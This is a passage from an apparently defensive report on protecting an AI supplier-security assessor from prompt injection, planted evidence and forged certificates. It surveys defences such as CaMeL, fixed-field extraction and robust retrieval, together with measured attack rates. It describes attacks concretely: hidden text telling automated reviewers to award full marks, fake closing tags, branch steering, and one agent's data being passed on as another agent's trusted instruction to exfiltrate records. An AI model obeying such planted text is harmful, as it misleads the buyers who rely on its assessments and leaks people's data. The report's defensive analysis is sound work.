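OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article's hopeful title refers to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. When the model operated a web browser in Anthropic's own software, attacks succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes with a chance of

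0.977^129 ≈ 0.05,

or 5%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate in one of Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

### Marking, training and filtering

The simplest defence is to mark untrusted text. The clinics' software could put Marlpit's page between two tags and tell the model that everything between them is evidence. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text to help the model recognise it. Another version repeats the buyer's question after the page. Marking makes injection harder, but Marlpit could put a fake closing tag on its page, followed by text that appears to come from the clinics. Hidden text in the peer-review experiments used a similar trick. Software can remove fake tags from the page or choose a random tag for each assessment, but the model may still follow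 an instruction inside the correct tags.

Developers also train models to prioritise the operator's instructions over those in a web page. A buyer gets this protection by choosing a well-trained model. However, the training targets commands, and SearchGEO showed that a planted false fact can succeed when a command fails.

Filters remove suspicious text before the main model reads it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DataFilter, in which a separate model receives the user's request along with the page and deletes only the instructions that don't belong. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker because an attacker can reword an instruction. Security documents are especially hard to filter because they are full of legitimate instructions. If Marlpit instructs staff in its policy to ignore emails that ask for passwords, a clumsy filter could delete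 the sentence that earns it credit for staff training.

Many published defences have failed adaptive testing, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Marking, training and filtering are still worth using because they are easy to apply and stop careless attacks. David C also recommends keeping logs of what the model receives and produces, because an attacker usually needs several attempts. If Marlpit's hidden text changes before every assessment, the failed versions in the logs are evidence of what Marlpit was trying to do.

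### Injection rates of current models

Anthropic has published results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which an attack counts as successful if it works at least once within a given number of attempts. The figures below come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
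| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for 15 attempts better reflects Marlpit's chances, because Marlpit can test drafts on a rented model and publish the one that works.

OpenAI's own tests gave lower figures for its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly by the user. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses. The two companies' results are not comparable because their tests used different attacks and counted attempts differently.

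The setting can affect how often attacks succeed more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the per-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 in a browser fell from 31.5% to 0.5% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. A buyer who builds an assessor directly on the model may not have those safeguards. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts on a restricted coding task. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

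These tests counted cases in which an agent carried out a malicious instruction. They did not measure scoring, so a model that refused the instruction might still have scored slightly more generously. In the peer-review experiments, even a small average rise in scores led GPT-5.4 to accept many more bad papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same caution applies here.

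### Limiting what a misled model can do

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from somebody, its powers should drop to those of that person. Marlpit may submit claims about its security but not award itself marks, so a model that has read Marlpit's pages should only be able to report claims.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to agents in general. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they describe six ways to build a more restricted one. The right-hand column shows how each could work for the clinics.

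| Pattern | How it works | In a security assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees the results | It chooses which standard report to run on Marlpit |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything | No page can add or cancel a search |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines | One policy document can't affect how the assessor reads another |
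| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The deciding model can file the auditor's name without seeing it |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The program records the audit date in the right place |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes text that later steps do not need | Marlpit's covering message is gone before the model writes its result |

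The researchers support these patterns with reasoning and ten case studies, not measured attack rates. UNU's assessor already comes close to "plan then execute" in its standard mode, where it sends four queries for each requirement. A fixed plan would also have blocked the attack in *FORGE*, where planted articles changed what the agent looked up next. However, it also prevents the assessor from following an unexpected lead, such as a news report that names an unknown subsidiary.

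### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known example of "code then execute". Suppose the clinics ask it to find the date of Marlpit's latest audit and add it to their records. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the page, uses a second, "quarantined" model to extract the date and saves the answer. The quarantined model reads the page but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program. A hidden instruction in the page can make the quarantined model return the wrong date, but it can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the program fetched the page.

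A wrong value could still do harm, so CaMeL also uses tags to track where each value came from and who may read it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a security policy checks these tags before each use of a tool and allows or denies the action. The clinics could write a policy that no value from Marlpit's own site may count as independent confirmation. The tag would keep a claim's origin attached to it through to scoring, though it would not show whether the claim is true.

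Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their software maps every path the program could take and tests each one against rules such as "never issue a score before searching for past incidents". If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and rewrites the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result: CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as before. In tests published in October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each task among several agents and made 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement.

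| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without any help, though the researchers warn that this may reflect the particular attacks tested. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts.

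CaMeL reduced usefulness more than the original result suggests. On 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One reason is that the privileged model must write a program to process each tool's output without seeing it, so it needs an exact description of that output's format in advance.

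The design reduces performance more on less predictable tasks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied it to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises, and its programs grew to about 40 branches. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A security assessment with a fixed list of criteria is much more predictable, so it should lose less performance.

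Foerster and colleagues also found a weakness they call branch steering. An attacker can influence which of the program's existing branches it takes, though not add new ones, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expects to click. Suppose the clinics' program searches the regulator's register only if Marlpit's site mentions a breach. If Marlpit deletes its old breach notice, the program will skip the register, as planned. The clinics can avoid this by searching the register every time.

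### Passing text from one agent to another

CaMeL failed in a few cases because one agent's data became another agent's instructions. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, a coordinating agent summarised them, and a third agent was meant to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider. The first two agents handled it safely as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to the outsider.

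The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that keeps outside material out of the instruction channel. No attack then succeeded in their tests. Usefulness fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Apte's course for auditors teaches a chain of this type. If the agents pass each other ordinary prose, a sentence hidden on Marlpit's page could pass from one agent to the next and reach the report-drafting agent inside another agent's request.

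### Replacing prose with fixed fields

A deciding model needs some information from the page. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the reading model pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a preset list, none of which can contain a command. They built a shopping agent, a calendar assistant and a bug-fixing agent this way. The calendar assistant, for example, received a list of possible meeting times and never saw the other person's email. They report that the success rate of their injection attacks fell to zero in all three agents.

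The clinics can rebuild their assessor in the same way. Marlpit has 39 of the 50 criteria, for a score of 3.9. The criterion it most wants to add requires either a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO 27001 certificate that covers its hosting service. A reading model takes one document at a time and fills in a form, and ordinary code then checks the form.

| Field | What the reading model may enter | What the code checks |
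|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | SOC 2 Type I, SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 certificate or none | The entry is on the list |
| Issuer | A number from the clinics' list of auditors and certification bodies, or 0 for any other | This body issues this kind of evidence |
| Date of issue | Day, month and year | The date exists, is not in the future and is recent enough |
| Months covered | A whole number | Above zero for a Type II report |
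| Scope | Hosting, office systems, both or unclear | Hosting is included |

The scorer is a formula that receives only the checked fields. A language model could also do the scoring, as long as it receives nothing else from the page.

### Tracing a hidden instruction

Marlpit now adds an invisible passage to its policy page, instructing automated reviewers to award full marks. The extraction software sends the passage to the reading model with the rest of the page. If the model ignores the instruction, it fills in the form correctly. If the model follows it, it still can't award marks, because the form has no field for them and the software accepts only the permitted entries. The scorer receives "SOC 2 Type I", a few numbers and "hosting", but not the instruction, so the score is still 3.9.

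A better-targeted hidden passage would tell the model to enter "SOC 2 Type II" and a period of twelve months. The code would accept both because they are permitted entries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their example of software that screens job applicants, where a hidden instruction can still make the reading model exaggerate a candidate's experience. The form limits the attack to a false claim, which Marlpit could have made without hidden text.

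One more check removes the advantage of hiding the false claim. The reading model must also copy the sentence that supports each entry, and code confirms that the sentence mentions a Type II report and appears in the text a human visitor can see. The sentence goes into a file for the human reviewer and never reaches the scorer. Marlpit would now have to publish the false claim where its employees and auditor could read it. The clinics should not ask another model to summarise that file for the reviewer, because any instruction in it would then reach a model that influences the decision.

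The choice of fields matters as much as the separation. If the form asked for a rating of Marlpit's patching from 0 to 10, a misled reading model could enter 10. Jacob and colleagues used such ratings for product reviews, but their shopping agent took the median of all the reviews, which limited the influence of any single manipulated review. A median gives little protection when Marlpit wrote every document. Factual fields such as dates are safer, and they also counter the leniency that models showed in the CIS Controls study. For example, a vague assurance that specialists regularly test the systems would leave the fields for the tester and the date empty.

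### What the form leaves out

A form records only what its designer thought of. Suppose Marlpit's auditor noted that two former employees kept their access for a month. This is useful to the clinics, but it would be left out unless the form had a field for exceptions. An unusually good safeguard would also be left out if no field covered it.

Strict lists can also cause false penalties. If Marlpit hired a competent local auditor who isn't on the clinics' list, the reading model enters 0 and the report earns nothing. It would be fairer to send such cases to a person, and to treat an empty field as a question for the supplier, as UNU's tool does with missing evidence. But each case sent to a person reduces the time the assessor saves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so the clinics need to keep the number of these cases manageable.

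### Tracing a false certificate

Marlpit removes the hidden text and publishes a forged ISO 27001 certificate instead. The certificate is dated last spring, covers the hosting service and names a real certification body that is on the clinics' list. All of its text is visible, and none of it is addressed to an AI system.

The reading model records the type of evidence, issuer, date and scope exactly as they appear. The code confirms that this body issues such certificates, that the date is recent and that hosting is included. The supporting sentence appears on the displayed page. With each part of the pipeline working as designed, the scorer counts the criterion as verified, which raises Marlpit's score to 4.0 and moves it into the "high" band.

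A stronger filter or a more obedient model would not have helped, because the certificate contains no instruction for them to block or ignore. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude false information from the attacks their method covers. A CaMeL-style tag would at least record that the certificate came from Marlpit's own site, and the clinics could refuse to count it until the certification body confirmed issuing it.

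## Checking claims at their source and weighing independent evidence

Marlpit's forged ISO 27001 certificate passed every check on its contents, but one query to the certification body would have exposed it. Many other claims have no issuer to ask, so the assessor has to compare several sources and decide how much weight each deserves.

### Certificates that an issuer can confirm

Checking with the issuer is easy when it keeps a searchable public register. Many certification bodies let visitors look up ISO 27001 certificates on their websites, and the IAF CertSearch database covers accredited certificates from many countries. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies basic security measures, also has a public search. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists cloud services that the US government has authorised for its agencies. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry too, but its first-level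 entries are self-assessments, so they only record what a company says about itself.

The assessor should take the register's address from its own list, because a link supplied by Marlpit could lead to a lookalike page. It then checks the certificate's legal name, dates, status and scope against the register. If it didn't check the scope, it could credit Marlpit's hosting service for a genuine certificate that covers only the head office. If the entry is missing, the assessor should ask Marlpit about it rather than assume forgery, because the register may be out of date or list a parent company instead.

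SOC 2 has no comparable public register, and the buyer normally gets the report from the supplier. The clinics can check that the audit firm is licensed and ask it to confirm the report, but this takes staff time and the firm may not answer without Marlpit's consent.

Even a genuine SOC 2 report covers less than the badge suggests. Marlpit decides which system the auditor examines. Of the five possible subjects (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), only security is compulsory. An auditor can give a favourable overall opinion and still list individual tests that failed. The report also does not cover the months after its period ends. Suppliers often fill this gap with a letter from their own management saying that nothing important has changed. Even confirmation from the audit firm would not expose reports issued without proper testing, like those Delve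 allegedly supplied.

### How cheap forgery weakens evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence separates secure firms from insecure ones:

likelihood ratio = share of secure firms that have it ÷ share of insecure firms that have it

If 90% of secure firms and 30% of insecure firms hold a badge, the ratio of the two rates is 3. Multiplying a buyer's initial odds that a firm is secure by this ratio gives the odds once the buyer knows the firm holds the badge. Even odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the firm is secure.

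If forgery becomes so cheap that 80% of insecure firms can display the badge, the ratio falls to

0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1,

and the chance to 53%. The badge looks the same as before and nearly every secure firm still has it, but it now tells the buyer almost nothing.

Checking with the issuer can restore most of a badge's value as evidence. Suppose 30% of insecure firms have genuine badges and 50% have forged ones. If the check catches nine forgeries in ten, only 35% of insecure firms still get credit, and the ratio rises from 1.1 to 0.9 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 2.6. If the firms with forged badges had instead bought genuine ones from a careless certifier, the check would catch none of them and the ratio would stay at 1.1.

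Likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two signals with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 9. A second copy of the same signal adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 3. An assessor that mistakes the copy for independent evidence will be far too confident.

### Ranking evidence by the cost of faking it

The table ranks evidence in a company's favour by how much it would cost to fake, starting with the most expensive. The order is a judgement based on how each kind of evidence arises, not on measured prices.

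| Evidence | What it would take to fake | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement by the assessor | Changing how the systems behave for as long as the scans continue | The company hides weak servers under another name |
| Register kept by the issuer | Deceiving or corrupting the issuer, or breaking into the register | The certificate is genuine but the audit was poor |
| Regulator's record | Deceiving a public authority, at the risk of prosecution | Most records concern failures, so a clean record may only mean that nobody investigated |
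| Established news outlet | Misleading a journalist and an editor | The article repeats a press release |
| Company's own page | Writing a sentence, with some legal risk | Nobody outside the company has checked it |
| Anonymous post | Writing a sentence, with little risk | The author may be the company, a customer or a competitor |

The right source also depends on the claim. A scan is hard to fake, but it can't show whether Marlpit tests its backups, so a customer who once had to restore data may be a better source. The company's own page deserves more trust when it reports bad news. Marlpit has reason to exaggerate its patching but none to invent a breach, so admitting one is strong evidence that it happened. An anonymous accusation isn't strong evidence, because a competitor could easily have written it.

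The assessor's software should establish where each page came from, rather than leaving the model to infer it from the text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim. However, in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that four models were no more likely to believe false reports labelled as coming from Reuters, AP and BBC News than the same reports under invented names. An assessor that verifies each page's domain does not have to rely on either result.

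### Combining honest and forged scores

Suppose the clinics' assessor reads five honest sources about Marlpit and derives a score out of 100 from each: 40, 42, 44, 46 and 48. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 44. Marlpit then plants two pages that each produce a score of 95. The mean rises to 58.6, but the median only to 46.

As long as honest scores outnumber forged ones, the median can't rise above 48, the highest honest score. With six forged pages against five honest ones, the median jumps to 95, while the mean is 71.8. Once the attacker has a majority, the median is therefore worse than the mean it was meant to improve on.

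*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea of limiting each source's influence and applies it to written answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using pages that a search has found. Normally the model reads all the pages together, so one malicious page can affect how it reads the others. The paper's method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each page or small group of pages separately, then combines the answers, an approach called "isolate-then-aggregate".

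For multiple-choice questions, combining the answers is a simple vote. Say a search returns ten pages and an attacker has planted one of them. If six of the nine honest pages support "no" and three support "yes", the planted page can raise "yes" only to four. The general condition is

lead of the winning answer among the honest pages > number of planted pages.

When this holds, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. Free-text answers are harder to count because two pages can give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword, then asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent ones.

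Xiang and colleagues' method could guarantee correct answers to up to 71% of multiple-choice questions when one page in ten was planted, but to at most 38% of questions with short written answers. A security assessor that asks whether Marlpit meets a fixed criterion is closer to the multiple-choice case. The 38% is a guaranteed minimum, and the method did better against actual attacks, cutting their success rates from over 90% to about 10%. But no guarantees held when the attacker controlled five pages in ten. Xiang and colleagues note that a robust answer is possible only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones.

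### ReliabilityRAG and the honest majority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses search rankings and contradictions between pages to choose which pages to base an answer on. The model first answers the question from each page separately. A smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and marks those that contradict each other. The software looks for the largest group of pages without a contradiction. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. Only the chosen group reaches the model that writes the final answer.

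The guarantee applies if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. The chance that a malicious page gets into the chosen group then approaches zero as the number of pages grows. With a perfect detector, the method tolerates any minority of malicious pages.

Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about recent news, with ten search results and a prompt injection in the top one. The attack cut the accuracy of an undefended system from 77% to 49%. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, and with RobustRAG from 71% to 68%. When the model wrote biographies, ReliabilityRAG lost much less quality than RobustRAG, partly because it gave the model whole pages instead of keywords.

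Two assumptions behind Shen and colleagues' method are doubtful when the clinics search for Marlpit. The first is that a high search ranking is a sign of reliability, because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation. But Marlpit's own site will probably come first in a search for its name, so the method would favour Marlpit's pages in a tie. (Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings, which they consider open to manipulation.) The second is that accurate pages will contradict the false ones. If Marlpit claims to test its backups every quarter and no other page mentions backups, the method has no contradiction to detect.

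*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested both methods against planted passages, three per question, that supported the same false answer in different words. The model read the five most relevant results for each question. At least one planted passage reached the model for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%. A few pages can therefore make up most of what the model reads, even if they are a tiny part of the web.

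When at least one planted passage got through, attacks on an undefended system succeeded 57.6% of the time. Both defences lowered this only to 51.2%, and they also reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6% when there was no attack. The attack success rate was 22.8% with one planted passage among the five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. These results don't contradict the guarantees, which require a smaller share of planted pages or cover only some questions.

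Li and colleagues' own method, CoordGuard, looks for groups of passages unusually similar in meaning to each other and to the question. Removing every such group cut attack success to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack dropped to 19.2%, because honest sources about the same fact resemble each other too. A milder setting preserved nearly all the accuracy but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

Later methods still need an honest majority. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which also has a formal guarantee, assumes that malicious pages make up less than half of the results. Adding more filters may not help either, since *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that layers of defence can fail together when they all judge the retrieved pages as a group. For a small firm like Marlpit, most of the results may come from the company itself even if it has planted nothing.

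### Testing sources for a common origin

All six forged pages about Marlpit might repeat one press release. If the assessor counts them as one source, the scores are 40, 42, 44, 46, 48 and 95, with a median of 45. If it counts them separately, the median is 95. The assessor therefore has to group sources by origin before it counts them.

News articles often share an origin for innocent reasons. Metales and colleagues compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Of the 150 matching pairs they classified, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

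Some models treat such copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior information about them. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | Three identical reports, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
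| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

These are small or older models, so a current one may do better. But the last column shows why an assessor should not just tell its model which reports are copies. The label had little effect on two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most claims from a single report but rejected every labelled claim, including true ones, apparently because it treated the label as a warning.

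Telling newer models to count each source once can also make their estimates worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources, told them how reliable and how closely related the reports were, and compared their estimates with the exact probability. When the errors in reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates got worse because they discarded useful evidence. GPT-6 Luna followed it much less closely, and its estimates improved slightly.

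Reports with a shared origin can still add some information. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for the number of independent sources that *k* related ones are worth, if their errors follow a normal distribution with equal spread and any two have a correlation of ρ:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Three reports with no correlation are worth three sources, and three exact copies are worth one. Ten articles with a correlation of 0.8 are worth

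10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 sources.

In practice the assessor doesn't know ρ, but the formula shows how little a pile of closely related articles can add.

Software can find many copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues' text comparison caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles reworded by a language model. They therefore added a second test, which marks the later of two articles as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, numbers and quotations do not appear in the earlier one. For example, if a trade website's article about Marlpit contains ten such details and eight of them appear in Marlpit's press release, only 20% are new, so the test marks the article as a copy.

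This test caught 91% of the articles reworded by one model and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. It also can't detect two people who agree on a lie and write separate accounts. An attacker can benefit from sheer numbers too. If the text comparison misses 8% of copies, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is

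1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%,

and the missed copy looks like a second source.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, explains why comparing wording cannot fully solve the problem. Three analysts may separately study a firm's accounts, bank payments and suppliers, and all predict that it will go bankrupt. Three others may make the same prediction after reading the same credit report. Their written conclusions could be identical, although the first three provide much more evidence. The assessor needs to know where the information in each report came from.

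For each claim, the assessor can ask who observed the fact and how. If a directory, a trade website and a reviewer all say that Marlpit patches within a week, but cite no source other than Marlpit, then Marlpit is the only known observer. A scan that detects new software versions each week would provide a second observation. Shared owners, authors, publication dates or unusual mistakes can reveal undisclosed connections between pages. The assessor should not count a page as independent evidence if it gives no basis for its claim.

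Several AI agents do not provide independent evidence if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared one feed, and rumour acceptance stayed above 50% even after a majority vote or a review by another model.

### What public evidence cannot show

Even if public evidence were weighed perfectly, the clinics would still lack much of what they need to know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about companies developing the most capable AI systems rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results apply elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some details have to stay confidential because attackers could use them. The paper therefore proposes that independent auditors examine internal records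 and systems and interview staff, under strict confidentiality rules.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Some of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI developers and could benefit from more auditing, but greater access justifies greater confidence regardless of their interests.

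The same reasoning applies to Marlpit, although the levels were not designed for hosting firms. The clinics can learn from public pages that Marlpit claims to patch its databases. Marlpit could also send them a patching report, but it might have edited the report. An auditor can test the claim by choosing 20 databases at random and reading their settings directly. An auditor who also checks the full list of machines can tell whether Marlpit left any out. Assessors should therefore report what access they had alongside a security score, because a 4.0 based on an inspection deserves more trust than a 4.0 based on public pages.

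Deeper access does not guarantee an honest result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also warn that a conclusion about a fast-changing AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Hosting firms probably change more slowly, but an inspection from last year can't show whether Marlpit has patched its databases this month.

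### Small organisations with little independent evidence

All these defences favour companies that other people write about. A small, secure firm may have no press coverage, no expensive certificate and few customer reviews, so it loses most when an assessor credits only independently confirmed claims.

Metales and colleagues measured a similar drawback in a simulated stream of news. One rule accepted a claim only after two apparently separate sources had reported it. The rule accepted 50% of true claims when half of them had a single source, and only 22% when 80% did. It still accepted more than 40% of the false claims that an attacker had spread by copying. Showing a model one report from each group of copies worked better. Across four models, this reduced the share of copied false claims they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims by at most 4.2 points.

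Likelihood ratios show when missing evidence should count against a company. Suppose independent articles about security practices exist for 10% of secure small firms and 8% of insecure ones. The likelihood ratio for having no such article is

0.90 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.98,

so its absence says almost nothing about a small firm's security. For large firms the shares might be 90% and 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2, and the silence would be a real warning. The assessor should therefore compare a company with others of its size.

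Ignoring every gap would create a different problem, because an insecure firm could then protect its score by publishing nothing. The assessor can instead give a range. For example, a small firm might meet 30 of the clinics' 50 criteria and fail 5, with no reliable evidence on the other 15. Under UNU's rule it would score 3.0, as if it had failed all 15. If it met all 15, it would score 4.5. With a result of "3.0 to 4.5", the clinics can see how much they don't know and which 15 questions to ask.

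The firm can answer those questions with private evidence, such as dated patching records or a live demonstration of a backup restore. Direct scans also help, since they work whether or not anyone has written about the company. Gathering and checking this evidence takes both sides more effort than reading public pages, and a full audit may cost a small supplier more than the contract is worth. If the supplier handles patient records, the clinics could pay for a limited inspection themselves, while a supplier that handles nothing sensitive might not need one.

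## Testing an assessor and deterring manipulation

An operator that adopts several of these defences still doesn't know how well they work together. It can't learn this from everyday use, because it rarely finds out which suppliers lied or what scores they deserved. It has to create test cases for which it already knows the answers.

### A paired test

In a paired test, the assessor scores the same company twice, once from clean evidence and once from evidence the operator has altered. The company's security is the same both times, so any difference between the scores comes from the alteration or chance.

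The clinics could save the web pages and search results for 60 of their suppliers, including Marlpit. Software between the assessor and the internet would then return only the saved copies, so the clinics could alter some of them without publishing anything false. In one altered copy, Marlpit's site claims backup tests that never took place. In another, a planted news story and forum thread repeat the claim. Human reviewers are part of the assessor, so they should take part in the test without knowing which cases are altered.

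*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test for search agents. A model wrote 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks such as misinformation and prompt injection. Each case has an ordinary question, a harmful outcome, guidelines for writing a misleading page and a checklist for judging the answer. The researchers added the misleading page to five real search results and ran each case three times.

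Dong and colleagues kept a case only if a baseline agent produced the harmful outcome with the misleading page and not without it. This removed attacks too weak to fool the baseline agent, and cases where it would have produced the harmful outcome anyway. The clinics can screen their alterations in the same way. However, screening also raises the attack success rate, and Dong and colleagues describe theirs as a measure of susceptibility, not of how often agents fail in real use.

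Their results show why the clinics should test the whole assessor and not just its model. Agents built on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, produced the harmful outcome in 90.5% of runs when given the results of a single search, 77.8% when they could search up to three times, and 57.4% when a deep-research program managed the searches. Much of the improvement came from searching more. When the researchers forced nine searches, the rate fell to 36.7% for the simpler agent and 46.2% for the deep-research program.

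### Telling manipulation from chance

A model can give different scores to identical evidence, so the assessor should also score the clean copy twice. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and also makes changes of known strength to find the smallest change the method can detect. The clinics could add a genuine certificate, which should raise the score by one criterion. If it doesn't, then a score that stays the same after a forged certificate is added doesn't show that the assessor can resist forgery.

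The table shows invented results for the 60 suppliers, scored on UNU's scale of 50 criteria worth 0.1 each. Each row compares a new run with the original clean run.

| Evidence in the new run | Average change in score | Suppliers that rose a band | Suppliers that fell a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same clean evidence | 0.00 | 2 | 2 |
| A false claim on the supplier's site | +0.12 | 11 | 1 |
| A hidden instruction | +0.01 | 3 | 2 |
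| Harmless text that resembles manipulation | −0.08 | 1 | 9 |

The false claim lifted 11 suppliers into a higher band, and chance lifted 2, so the claim worked in about 9 of 60 cases, or 15%. The average rise of 0.12 is only about one criterion, but that is enough to move up a supplier just below the next band.

The last row measures false penalties for harmless text, such as image descriptions for blind visitors or a notice asking AI companies not to copy the site. The text pushed 9 honest suppliers down a band, 7 more than dropped by chance. An operator that tested only attacks would have missed these penalties.

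Comparing each supplier with itself makes the test more sensitive, because differences between suppliers cancel out. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing and averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. But the clinics should base their error margins on the number of suppliers, not runs, since three runs on one supplier are not three independent results. *evalci* (2026) cites earlier work in which allowing for such repetition made error margins more than three times as large.

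### What a clean result proves

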